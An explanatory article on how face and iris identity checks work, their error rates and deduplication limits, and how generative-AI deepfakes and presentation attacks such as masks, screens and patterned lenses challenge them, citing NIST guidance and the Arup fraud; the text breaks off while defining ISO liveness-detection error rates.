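# Face and iris checks against AI impersonation: can a body feature tie a person to an account or avatar?

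## What a biometric identity check does, and what generative AI changes

A biometric identity check uses a feature of the body to decide whether the person behind an account is its owner. The usual feature is the face, because nearly every phone has a camera and most identity documents carry a portrait. Some systems instead use the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, whose fine texture differs between people and even between one person's two eyes. Banks run these checks when customers open accounts online, and governments run them before granting access to sensitive services. Some video-call services and identity projects now use them to verify the person behind an on-screen image. All of these checks have relied on the assumption that a face that matches, moves and responds belongs to someone in front of the camera. Generative models, which produce new images, video and sound after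 training on existing ones, have made that assumption unsafe.

### Opening an account, step by step

Suppose a woman opens a bank account from her phone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set out a sequence of steps for such cases, which federal agencies must follow and anyone else may use. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) separates picking out one individual, checking her identity documents, and confirming that they belong to her.

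She begins by photographing her passport or driving licence and entering a few details, such as her name, date of birth and address, which together should identify one person among the bank's customers. The bank then checks that the document is genuine and compares the details with records from a source it trusts. If both checks pass, the bank knows that the document is real and that a person of that name exists, but not who is holding the phone. A thief with a stolen passport would also have passed these checks.

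Next, the user takes a selfie, or an iris system captures a close-up of the eye. This image ties the session to a body. Software also runs liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Passing this test does not establish who that person is.

The software turns the face or iris image into a template, a set of numbers stored for comparison. Creating a template does not prove identity by itself. The software uses templates because two photographs of the same face never match pixel by pixel, while a good template changes little with light, angle and expression.

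The bank can now compare the selfie's template with one computed from the portrait on the document. This is verification, a one-to-one comparison that checks whether someone is the person an account or, at this stage, a document belongs to. A good enough score links the living person to the document and so to the name. If the document holds no iris image, an iris capture cannot make this link and can only start a record. The first capture of a face or iris, against which the system compares later captures, is the enrolment, though NIST uses that word more broadly for setting up the account as a whole.

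The bank creates the account and links it to something she will use to log in, such as a cryptographic key in her phone. It also sends a notice to an address it has already confirmed, so that if someone else has used her identity, the real person has a chance to find out. Temoshok and colleagues require the notice to explain how to object.

At later logins, the bank checks only that the person logging in is the person who enrolled, without rechecking the passport. Often the phone compares the face with a template its owner stored during setup, then unlocks the key. The bank receives a signature made with the key and never sees the face, so its confidence depends on both the link from face to phone and the link from phone to account. The volume on logins in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommends comparison on the device. It permits a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator,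 such as the phone, and requires services to offer a non-biometric alternative.

### Four claims that people confuse

A clerk who reads "identity verified" on a screen may take it to mean a good deal more than the check established. Four different claims are in play:

1. **This is a live human.** Liveness detection supplies the evidence, and the claim is as true of a thief as of the owner.
2. **This is the same human as at enrolment.** The evidence is a match with the stored template. Nobody needs to know a name.
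3. **This human has a legal name, and it is the one on the account.** This takes a genuine document, a trusted record behind it, and a match between the person and the portrait.
4. **This human has only one account.** The evidence comes from deduplication, a search of everyone enrolled, to stop one person from enrolling twice.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A man who has obtained passports in two names will match the photo in each, and only a search of everyone enrolled would show that he is there twice. World, a project that scans irises, aims to establish the first and fourth claims without the legal name. This combination is called proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds only one such account. The search establishes uniqueness only within the system that ran it, so someone with one account at each of five banks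 would count as unique at all five.

None of the four covers what the person intends or who put her up to it. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* describes an attacker who poses as a potential employer and gets a genuine applicant to hand over her identity evidence. Such an attacker may also talk her into completing the check herself. She would pass because she is alive, matches her passport, gives her own name and has no other account, but the attacker may still end up in control of the new account.

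### Two ways for a comparison to go wrong

Two captures of the same person never produce identical templates, so the software computes a similarity score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. The threshold affects two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between captures of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

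An invented example shows how changing the threshold trades one error for the other. A system scores 1,000 comparisons of people with themselves and 100,000 comparisons between different people on a scale from 0 to 100. At a threshold of 70, 10 genuine comparisons fail and 10 comparisons between different people pass, so the FNMR is 1% and the FMR is 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 80 might cut the false matches to one, an FMR of 1 in 100,000, but the system would then reject 50 genuine comparisons, or 5%. Lowering it to 60 might reject only 2 genuine comparisons but let through 100 false matches. To reduce both errors at once, the bank needs better images or a better algorithm.

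The setting at 70 is the minimum that Temoshok and colleagues require for opening an account. For logins, NIST requires the same FMR and recommends an FNMR under 5%. Designers usually favour a low FMR because a rejected owner can try again or log in some other way, whereas a stranger who is accepted gains access to the account.

Deduplication needs a much lower FMR, because each search compares the newcomer with everyone enrolled. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a newcomer to a system with a million members would falsely match about 100 of them. Temoshok and colleagues allow at most 1 search in 1,000 to pick out the wrong person. For a million members, that requires an FMR of roughly one in a billion, if the comparisons are treated as independent. They also forbid a service to refuse anyone because of such a search until a human has reviewed the result, and give the example of twins who submit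 photographs for different accounts.

How testers measure the FMR matters more than its size. They use "zero-effort" impostors, people who simply present their own face against somebody else's template. NIST therefore warns that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks", and gives this as one reason why a biometric match is not enough by itself at login. A system with an FMR of one in a billion may tell strangers apart very well and still accept a faithful copy of the right face, because the copy matches the template.

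### What generative models change

A face is not secret, because anyone can photograph it, and NIST points out that a high-resolution camera can also capture an iris pattern. A photograph was of limited use to an impostor, however, because it could not show the head turning on request. Masks and edited video could overcome that limit, but they took some skill and preparation.

Generative AI has sharply reduced the effort needed to imitate a live face. *FiCA* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's Codec Avatars Lab and two Korean universities, makes a photorealistic 3D head from a single casual portrait in about five seconds. A user can then animate the head in real time with any poses and expressions they choose. *Avatar Forcing* (2026), from researchers at KAIST, NTU Singapore and DeepAuto.ai, turns a still portrait into a talking head that reacts to the other person's speech, nods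 and laughter with a delay of about half a second. Both projects aim to improve virtual communication. Together they show that one public photograph can now be turned into a face that moves and responds, but their results cover visual quality, speed and expressiveness, not whether such a face would pass an identity check.

NIST does not treat AI as a separate type of threat because, in its view, attackers use AI tools to carry out or scale up attacks its rules already address, such as forged documents and impersonation. That seems a sound way to organise defences, but it understates the loss of some informal tests. In 2024, journalists and the Hong Kong police advised people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head and to watch for distortion. That advice becomes much weaker against a likeness whose user can move its head into any pose.

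### The Arup case

The best-known fraud of this kind involved no biometric check. Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with what seemed to be the firm's chief financial officer and other staff. Prakash (2024) reports in Fortune's *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transactions. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. The company's inquiry began about a week after the first contact. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

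According to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation. The only identity check was the victim recognising the faces; no software compared them with a template. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said the attackers had compromised none of the firm's systems. Greig later tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself, which took about 45 minutes and, he said, was not very convincing.

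The case is also weak evidence about likenesses that respond. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator from June 2024, says police believe the fraudsters played a recording made from public video, with no interaction. They gave the instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The same reply describes a smaller fraud that is closer to the subject here, because the false face was used to apply to lenders rather than to deceive a colleague. Police suspected a local syndicate of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply to finance companies for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The sum was HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people.

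An attacker who wants to defeat the check itself can target several points in it, and may combine methods. NIST gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person pictured on a stolen driving licence.

| Place in the chain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | An impostor enrols under a stolen or invented identity |
| Camera | Someone shows a working camera a print, a screen or a mask (a presentation attack) |
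| Data stream | Someone puts false images or video into the data after the camera (an injection attack) |
| Comparison | The software accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one |
| Stored data | Someone steals or alters images or templates |
| After login | Someone else takes over the session, or the owner hands it over |

### What experts and the public believe

People's trust in these checks does not closely match where the checks are weak. In *Identity Deepfake Threats to Biometric Authentication Systems*, He, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied how experts judge biometric defences against deepfakes, and how far the public understands and trusts them. They surveyed 408 people working in British government, technology, finance, healthcare and academia, and interviewed 25 experts from several countries and 12 members of the public. Of the people surveyed, 51% used biometrics several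 times a day and 88% used them for banking.

Nearly all the experts consulted by He and colleagues thought that generative models had raised the risk of biometric fraud, and most considered face and voice especially vulnerable. Some wrongly cited the Hong Kong fraud as a case of compromised biometric systems. Several recommended using signals that people do not consciously control, such as tiny eye movements. One expert said deepfakes could not reproduce these signals, while another said they already did so "pretty convincingly". The study did not test any of the systems, so it does not resolve this disagreement.

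The twelve members of the public valued biometrics mainly for convenience, and some reasoned that a method must be secure if a bank or government endorsed it. More than half suspected that face recognition could be hacked. Most thought the iris was the strongest safeguard because it is unique and seems hard to copy, though only two mentioned ever having used iris recognition. The group was small and recruited through a university mailing list, so their answers are weak evidence of what the British public thinks.

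## How well face and iris features tell people apart

The members of the public who trusted the iris most were right about its uniqueness. Strangers are less likely to match by mistake when a body feature has more random variation, and an iris has far more than a face.

### From two faces to one score

Face software finds the face in each image, then turns and scales it to a standard position. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers called a vector, which serves as the template. Developers train the network on many pictures of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person give vectors that are closer together than those of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond to anything a person would recognize, such as the width of a nose.

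The software then reduces two vectors to a single similarity score, on a scale that varies by developer. *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), lists the scores that several algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same photographs 2521, a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how the same algorithm scores pairs of strangers.

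The Lennon example also shows how much the algorithms have improved in a decade. In another demonstration, Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among portraits of 12 million other people and searched for it with later and worse pictures. Ten current algorithms ranked him first even from a full-profile photograph, though they failed on a few harder pictures. Very poor images, injuries, young age and long gaps between photographs still cause errors. When one algorithm from early 2024 searched for people enrolled as young teenagers ten years before, it missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys.

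### From an iris to an IrisCode

The classic iris method uses a fixed formula, while face software uses a trained network. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, introduced the method in 1993, and most iris systems still use some version of it. *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* (Daugman, 2006) describes the steps.

A camera lights the eye with near-infrared light because dark brown irises, which at least 90% of the world's people have, show little structure in ordinary light. Infrared brings out craters and strands of tissue in all of them. Software then separates the iris from the rest of the picture, a step called segmentation. It traces the edge of the pupil, the outer edge of the iris and the two eyelids, and marks any eyelashes or reflections that cover the texture.

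Next, the software maps the ring of the iris onto a standard grid, as if it were a rubber sheet. Each point gets two coordinates, its angle around the pupil and its distance across the iris, from 0 at the pupil's edge to 1 at the outer boundary. This cancels differences in image size and pupil width, but it assumes that iris tissue stretches evenly, which Daugman concedes may be questionable.

The software encodes the iris using Gabor filters, which are short bursts of waves that fade out at the edges. It lays filters of several sizes over patches of the iris and measures how the light and dark texture lines up with the waves. Each measurement has a strength and a phase, where the phase is the texture's position within the wave's cycle. The software discards the strength, because it changes with lighting and contrast, and uses two bits to record which quarter of the cycle the phase falls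 in. Neighbouring quarters differ in only one bit, so a small measuring error flips one bit at most. The 1,024 measurements make a 2,048-bit string called the IrisCode. A second string of the same length, the mask, marks the bits that eyelids, lashes or reflections have spoiled.

To compare two eyes, the software counts the positions where their codes disagree, ignoring any position that either mask rules out:

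Hamming distance = usable bits that disagree ÷ usable bits compared

Identical iris codes have a distance of 0. For two different eyes, each bit is as likely to agree as to disagree, so the distance is near 0.5. The distance between two images of the same eye is usually well below that. *Searching for doppelgängers* (Daugman and Downing, 2015) puts the average below 0.15. In tests by World, the iris-scanning project, the typical distance was about 0.08 within a single session and 0.2 between sessions, which were often weeks apart.

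Two corrections complete the comparison. Heads and cameras tilt, so the software typically compares the codes in seven rotations and keeps the lowest distance. Taking the best of seven tries lowers the typical distance between strangers from 0.5 to about 0.45. The software also allows for the number of bits it could use, because a low distance is less impressive when it comes from few bits, just as seven heads in ten tosses is less surprising than seventy in a hundred. The standard correction takes 911 usable bits, n, as normal:

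corrected distance = 0.5 − (0.5 − raw distance) × √(n/911)

A raw distance of 0.30 between two iris codes stays at 0.30 when 911 bits are compared. If drooping eyelids leave only 400 bits to compare, the adjusted distance is 0.37, which is too high for a match at the thresholds operators normally use.

### The biometric birthday problem

Any threshold will wrongly match some pairs of strangers, and deduplication compares everyone with everyone. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023), Daugman uses the birthday problem to calculate how quickly the opportunities for a false match grow as more people are added. Among just 23 people, a shared birthday is more likely than not, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

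For a biometric system, the question is how many people it takes before at least one pair probably matches by mistake. A group of N people forms N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR, so all of them avoid it with probability

(1 − FMR)^(N(N − 1)/2)

A collision becomes likelier than not when this drops below one half. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

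N(N − 1)/2 × ln(1 − FMR) < −0.693

For a small FMR, ln(1 − FMR) is almost exactly −FMR, and for a large group N(N − 1) is almost N². Rearranging gives

N > √(1.386/FMR)

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to produce at least one false match. The group forms 703 pairs, and if the pairs are independent, the chance of no false match is 0.999 to the power 703, or 0.495.

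Because of the square root, an FMR a hundred times lower allows a group only ten times larger. The group sizes below are Daugman's. The last column, derived from them, gives the chance that the next person to join a group of that size will falsely match someone in it.

| FMR | People before a collision is likelier than not | Chance that the next newcomer falsely matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 | 1 in 27 |
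| 1 in 10,000 | 119 | 1 in 84 |
| 1 in a million | 1,177 | 1 in 850 |
| 1 in a billion | 37,229 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.2 million | 1 in 850,000 |
| 1 in a billion billion | 1.2 billion | 1 in 850 million |

Daugman's criterion is severe because a single collision anywhere in the population counts as failure, even if a human reviewer could resolve it. The last column is closer to what a newcomer would experience, and by that measure a system can grow well beyond the sizes in the middle column before it becomes unusable. Still, national programmes are enormous. India checked each applicant for its Aadhaar identity number against everyone already enrolled, because people had a motive to claim subsidies twice. India's 1.4 billion people form about a billion billion pairs.

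### Faces in small and large crowds

Daugman, who developed the rival method of iris recognition, says that a face-based search at India's scale "would drown in False Matches from the very beginning". His benchmark for faces, an FMR of 1 in 1,000, comes from tests published between 2016 and 2018. Face recognition has improved a good deal since then, and Grother now charts errors at an FMR of one in a million, a rate Apple also claims for the face unlock on its phones. Daugman's conclusion still holds at that rate, because a newcomer to a system with 1.4 billion members would falsely match about 1,400 of them.

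Grother's success in finding his own portrait among those of 12 million people is consistent with this, because his portrait was in the collection and only had to rank first. A search for duplicates must also return no match when the newcomer is not in the collection, which is much harder when the collection is large.

One-to-one verification needs far less accuracy. Good face algorithms can easily meet the FMR of 1 in 10,000 and FNMR of 1 in 100 that Temoshok and colleagues require for opening an account. NIST also requires services to have independent bodies test their algorithms periodically, to assess them under conditions close to real use, and to publish the results. Conditions matter because a phone selfie and a small, laminated portrait are harder to match than two studio photographs.

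In the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally, systems from 16 vendors compared identity documents with selfies that 1,632 volunteers took on three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. (A separate track tested liveness detection.) Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met the Rally's minimum standards and five met all of its stricter goals. Three systems rejected more than half of the genuine comparisons. A researcher at the test facility suggested that faulty configuration or trouble processing the images might explain the high rejection rates. Some systems had problems before matching began because they could not properly crop the portrait from the document.

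Results against impostors who are demographically similar to the person on the document matter more for security. The median system made 11 times as many false matches in these comparisons, and only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate. Shufti, one of the five leaders, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the rate that NIST allows overall. Paravision, another of the five, says in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* that it alone stayed below 1 in 10,000 against similar impostors. This is the vendor's own claim, but it fits the general picture that such a low rate is possible but rare.

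Grother shows the same effect in finer detail for a single algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. The nominal FMR was 1 in 33,000, but the FMR was about 1 in 24,000 for two men from the same Eastern European country and about 1 in 1,550 for two men from the same West African country. For many pairs of men from different parts of the world, it was one in a million or lower. A single FMR is an average over all these pairs, so it depends on who was in the test. Because the birthday formula uses such an average, it will underestimate collisions in a population whose members resemble one another more than the people in the test did.

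Twins are the limiting case. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, ran face algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins, with thresholds that gave an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for ordinary strangers of the same sex. Five of the most accurate algorithms produced these rates:

| Pair | Share of comparisons that the algorithms accepted as one person |
|---|---|
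| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3–16% |

Algorithms that were better at recognising people in general were no better at separating twins. The few that could tell identical twins apart were so inaccurate that they also failed to match pictures of the same twin. A stricter threshold would not help, because one high enough to keep twins apart would reject owners so often that the system would be useless. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest looking at skin texture in high-resolution images. Many networks lose this detail because they shrink the picture first to save time.

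Grother's 2026 slides still show both identical twins and same-sex fraternal twins scoring above the match threshold. He reports that 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin and 2.4% have a fraternal twin. This weakness is tolerable for a bank's one-to-one check because very few customers have a twin who would try to steal from them. A system that admits each person only once would turn away the second twin in nearly every identical pair if it relied on faces alone.

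### Why irises rarely collide

Faces share a basic layout, with eyes above a nose above a mouth, and the left half largely mirrors the right, while iris texture has no comparable layout. Daugman measures this difference as entropy, which here means the number of fair coin tosses that would be equally unpredictable.

An IrisCode has 2,048 bits but nowhere near 2,048 tosses' worth of entropy, because its bits are not independent. A strand of tissue that runs outward from the pupil affects many bits along its length, and the filters blur neighbouring positions together. To find out how many independent tosses remain, Daugman looks at how widely the distances between strangers spread around 0.5. The more coins one tosses, the closer the share of heads stays to one half. If p is the chance that two bits disagree and σ is the standard deviation of the distances, then

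number of independent tosses = p(1 − p)/σ²

In a West African database with about 1.36 million pairings, σ was 0.0331. Dividing 0.25 by σ² gives 228 coin tosses, or 228 bits of entropy. Daugman's general estimate is about 245 bits, with a range of about 225 to 265 across populations. The lower figures come from irises with coarser texture, which is common in people of Sub-Saharan African descent.

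Fewer than one in a billion runs of 245 fair coin tosses gives under 30% heads. The software can therefore accept two iris codes as a match when nearly a third of their bits disagree, and still hardly ever match two strangers. Lowering the share of bits allowed to disagree by one percentage point reduces false matches by a factor of roughly six to ten.

For years other researchers doubted these predictions, since no other biometric came close. Part of the trouble lay in the data. If a single person appears in a collection of N people under two names, the software will correctly match them, the testers will count an error, and the measured FMR cannot fall below 2/N² however good the method is. NIST avoided this by comparing two populations that lived and worked far apart, so that nobody could belong to both. It searched 315,000 iris images against 3.9 million others, which made 1.2 trillion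 comparisons. Daugman sets NIST's results beside his predictions:

| Largest distance accepted as a match | Predicted FMR | FMR that NIST measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.33 | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.28 | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

The predicted and measured rates agree closely over a more than millionfold range, and few claims in biometrics have held up in a test this large. At the strictest setting, the measured rate of 1 in 40 billion is about twice the prediction, but it reflects only about 30 matches in the whole experiment, too few to draw firm conclusions from.

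The false match rate (FMR) also varies less from person to person for irises than for faces. Daugman and Downing tested whether some eyes are unusually prone to false matches by comparing each of 316,250 eyes with 316,250 others, from a border-control database that spans 152 nationalities. Less than 1% of the eyes deviated meaningfully from the common pattern.

Even so, one eye is not enough for a whole country under Daugman's strict criterion. With an accepted distance of 0.28, a collision becomes more likely than not in a population of 134,000 if entropy is 225 bits, or about a million if it is 265 bits. Lowering the accepted distance to 0.24 raises these populations to 16 million and 278 million.

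### Two eyes and the assumption of independence

A person's two irises differ about as much as the irises of strangers, so a system can use both. Daugman puts the chance that two different eyes match at about 10⁻¹⁰ when the system accepts distances up to 0.29. If a match between two people's left eyes is independent of a match between their right eyes, the chance that both pairs match is about 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. By the birthday formula, a population would then need nearly 12 billion people, more than are alive, before it was more likely than not that some two of them matched in both eyes.

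Nobody has measured a rate of 10⁻²⁰, and nobody could, because it would take many millions of times more comparisons than the 1.2 trillion at NIST. The figure depends on a person's two irises being independent, which is nearly but not quite true. Both irises grow from the same genes, and if those genes made them slightly alike, a stranger whose left iris resembled someone's would be slightly more likely to have a similar right iris too.

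The evidence on whether identical twins' irises are more alike than those of unrelated people has shifted a little. In *Analysis of Iris Images from Twins Day*, Matey, Grother and Quinn (2020) used two commercial algorithms on irises photographed at a twins festival and saw no evidence that identical twins score differently from unrelated people. In *Broken Symmetries, Random Morphogenesis, and Biometric Distance*, Daugman and Downing (2020) found a small but statistically significant difference between genetically identical and non-identical eyes. NIST reports on a results page for its continuing iris tests, updated in May 2026, that Daugman told a 2023 meeting of experts that the correlation between genetically identical eyes is much stronger in at least some newer matchers that use deep learning, as face recognition does. A network that learns its own features may pick up inherited ones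 that the old fixed filters mostly miss.

Only a strong dependence between the two eyes would do practical harm. If a match in one eye made a match in the other a hundred times likelier than chance, the combined FMR would rise from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸, and Daugman's critical population would drop from 12 billion to 1.2 billion. His claim about the whole planet would fail, but a newcomer's risk of a false match in a system with eight billion members would still be less than one in a hundred million. The conclusion that two good iris images can separate billions of people is therefore much more secure than the fragile 10⁻²⁰ estimate.

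### Either eye or both eyes

Good images are hard to get, so a system that searches for repeat enrolments has to allow for bad ones. In this kind of search, a false match causes the system to turn away an honest newcomer, while a false non-match lets someone enrol twice.

WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, which reproduces the technical white paper of Worldcoin, as World was then called, works through the choice between two rules. Under the either-eye rule, the system treats a newcomer as already enrolled if one eye matches. Under the both-eyes rule, it needs both to match. The white paper's cautious estimate for outdoor use is an FMR of 10⁻⁶ and an FNMR of 0.005 for a single eye. Treating the eyes as independent gives:

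- Either eye: FMR = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶, and FNMR = 0.005² = 0.000025
- Both eyes: FMR = (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁻¹², and FNMR = 1 − (1 − 0.005)² ≈ 0.01

The chance that an honest newcomer falsely matches at least one of n enrolled people is 1 − (1 − FMR)ⁿ. Under the either-eye rule, this is 18% with 100,000 people enrolled and 86% with a million, so the system would soon turn away nearly everyone. It would miss only 1 in 40,000 people who try to enrol a second time. The both-eyes rule wrongly refuses only 1 newcomer in 1,000 when a billion people have enrolled, and about 500,000 in total as enrolment grows to that size. However, about 1% of people who try to enrol a second time succeed.

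The white paper also cites figures for two better-performing systems, one that Daugman reported and one from the Japanese company NEC. The same arithmetic gives a sense of how much depends on the starting rates:

| Single-eye rates | Either eye: newcomers refused at 1 million members | Both eyes: newcomers refused at 1 billion members | Both eyes: repeat enrolments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate (FMR 10⁻⁶, FNMR 0.5%) | 86% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
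| Daugman (FMR 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, FNMR 0.014%) | 20% | 1 in 83,000 | 0.03% |
| NEC (FMR 10⁻⁸, FNMR 4.5%) | 2% | 1 in 10 million | 9% |

Under the either-eye rule, a system with a billion members would refuse almost every newcomer in all three cases. WorldDAO concludes that a system for billions must use the both-eyes rule, and the arithmetic supports choosing it over the either-eye rule.

The either-eye and both-eyes rules are the extremes, and software can also combine the evidence from both eyes into one score. NIST tested one recent algorithm with 500,000 people enrolled, at a threshold where 1 search in 1,000 wrongly picks someone out. It missed 11.3% of the people it should have found with one eye, and 0.6% with both. In an earlier NIST test, *IREX IV* (Quinn, Grother and Ngan, 2013), a second eye only halved the misses. When the most accurate systems failed, it was almost always because of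 poor images, such as those with an eye closed or turned away. Someone who blinks or looks aside spoils both images at once, so misses in the two eyes are less independent than assumed in the calculation above. The either-eye rule is therefore worse at catching repeat enrolments than calculated, and the both-eyes rule slightly better.

It is harder to tell which row of the table describes World's own system. WorldDAO says that performance outside the laboratory was already close to Daugman's figures. In a test on 2.5 million pairs of images, the software made no errors, but the images came from only 303 people, some of them contributors to the project. Even 2.5 million independent comparisons without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 800,000. The white paper's figure of one false match in 40 trillion is therefore an extrapolation. WorldDAO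 acknowledges the need for larger and more diverse data.

Another reason to treat the 1% as optimistic is that testers measure the FNMR on people who want the system to recognise them. A person who enrols a second time wants to avoid being recognised. Grother lists this kind of evasion and impersonation as the two aims of an attack on the camera.

### Uniqueness and secrecy

Entropy makes chance matches between strangers rare, but it offers no protection against a copy.

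A stricter iris threshold makes chance matches rarer but does little to stop a faithful copy of the enrolled eye. Daugman predicts that lowering the accepted distance from 0.33 to 0.28 makes a chance match about 30,000 times rarer. A faithful copy may lie at a distance of 0.1 or 0.2, as the owner's own images do, so it passes at either setting. Tightening the threshold further would start to shut out the owner before it reliably shut out the copy. Face recognition has the same problem, because a network that places every picture of one person close together will also place a good synthetic picture of that person there.

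Daugman compares the power of iris entropy to that of randomness in cryptography, and the comparison holds for guessing. Nobody will guess a random 245-bit password, just as nobody's iris will happen to match a given stranger's. But a password works only while it stays secret, and irises and faces are on view all day. Temoshok and colleagues therefore state that a biometric comparison does not by itself prevent attacks that insert forged images, and they require other defences alongside it.

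Faces and irises differ in how easily someone can obtain a usable image. Grother rates faces as easy and irises as difficult. Few databases hold irises, reflections and low resolution make them hard to photograph, and brown eyes need near-infrared light. Members of the public told He and colleagues that the iris seems hard to copy, and they were right to the extent that a usable image is hard to obtain. The iris's 245 bits don't make it harder to copy, because a sharp infrared image of the eye contains all of them.

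## Fakes shown to the camera and how liveness detection catches them

Unless an impostor bypasses the camera with an injection attack, they must use a physical object to show it a copied face or iris, such as a sheet of paper, a phone screen, a mask or a lens worn on the eye. Liveness detection looks for traces of that object in what the camera records. A generative model can greatly improve the picture on a screen but doesn't change the screen, so these checks still work to some extent against generated faces.

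### What each kind of fake lacks

The US Department of Homeland Security, whose tests supply most of the public evidence on faces, sorts presentation attacks by how much effort they take. According to Paravision (2026), class A covers printouts and screen replays, class B covers masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covers specialised hardware and more expensive fakes. Iris researchers sort attacks by the object shown to the camera. Yadav and Ross (2025) list printed eyes, artificial eyes and cosmetic contact lenses in *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*. Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) also test against electronic displays and images of dead people's eyes in *Diff-IrisPAD*.

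| Fake | What the camera may find missing or wrong |
|---|---|
| Printed face or eye | No depth or natural movement, and paper reflects light differently from skin |
| Screen | No depth, and the screen gives off its own light and may show a fine grid of pixels |
| Mask | Stiffness around the eyes and mouth, and a surface that scatters light differently from living skin |
| Artificial eye | No reaction of the pupil to light, and none of the small, restless movements of a living eye |
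| Patterned contact lens | Very little, because the eye is alive and only the texture over the iris is false |

These are tendencies, and a poor capture can hide any of them. Blur removes a screen's pixel grid, and bad lighting can make real skin look flat.

The patterned contact lens is an unusual fake because it sits on a live eye, so the wearer blinks, the pupil reacts and the eyeball has its proper shape. It can be detected because its printed pattern sits in front of the iris and doesn't stretch when the pupil changes size. Many people also wear such lenses for their looks. For an attacker, they are most useful against deduplication, because they can hide an iris that is already enrolled. Besides such evasion and impersonation, Yadav and Ross list creating an invented identity as a third aim of attacks.

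### Passive and active checks

Passive detection analyses an ordinary selfie or short video, and the user does nothing extra. The software is usually a neural network trained on examples of real people and fakes. It returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, as with matching. NIST tested 82 passive face algorithms in 2023. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, the best of them caught most fakes in the laboratory, and combining several algorithms improved the results.

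Active detection requires the person or the device to do something during the capture. The person may have to blink or move their head, two examples given in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026). A phone can also flash coloured light at the face and check the reflections, or project a pattern of infrared dots to measure depth.

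Asking the user to turn their head does little to rule out a screen showing one of the animated heads described earlier. A check that measures depth or the reflection of a known light should work better, because it tests the object in front of the camera rather than the behaviour of the face. This is an inference from how the checks work, because the published results of the US tests group all active systems together, whatever they ask the user to do.

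### Cues particular to the iris

An iris scanner has its own near-infrared lamps, which give it evidence that a selfie camera lacks. The wet, curved surface of the eye reflects each lamp as a small bright spot whose position depends on the lamp's. Flat paper does not reflect light this way. Materials that look realistic to a person may also look wrong in infrared. For example, most ordinary screens emit very little infrared, so they appear dark to the scanner.

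Pupil movement is a second cue. A living pupil starts to narrow within a fraction of a second when visible light on the eye brightens, and its size wavers slightly even in steady light. A still picture, a simple artificial eye or a dead eye shows neither change. However, a person wearing a patterned contact lens passes this test because the pupil behind the lens is real.

Depth is the third cue. The iris lies behind a transparent dome, so its position relative to reflections on the dome shifts with the viewing angle. Some researchers have measured depth with a light-field camera, which records the direction of incoming light as well as its brightness.

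Testing the pupil requires a short video, and measuring depth usually requires special optics. Most published research on iris detectors uses only single infrared images. Its error rates therefore measure how well the software judges texture and reflections, and may be a poor guide to how a purpose-built scanner with several sensors, such as World's Orb, would perform.

### Two error rates, and a third from NIST

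ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, separates mistakes about attackers from mistakes about real people. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) covers the attackers, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers everyone else:

APCER = attacks of one type that the software takes for real people ÷ all attacks of that type

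BPCER = real people that the software takes for attacks ÷ all real people

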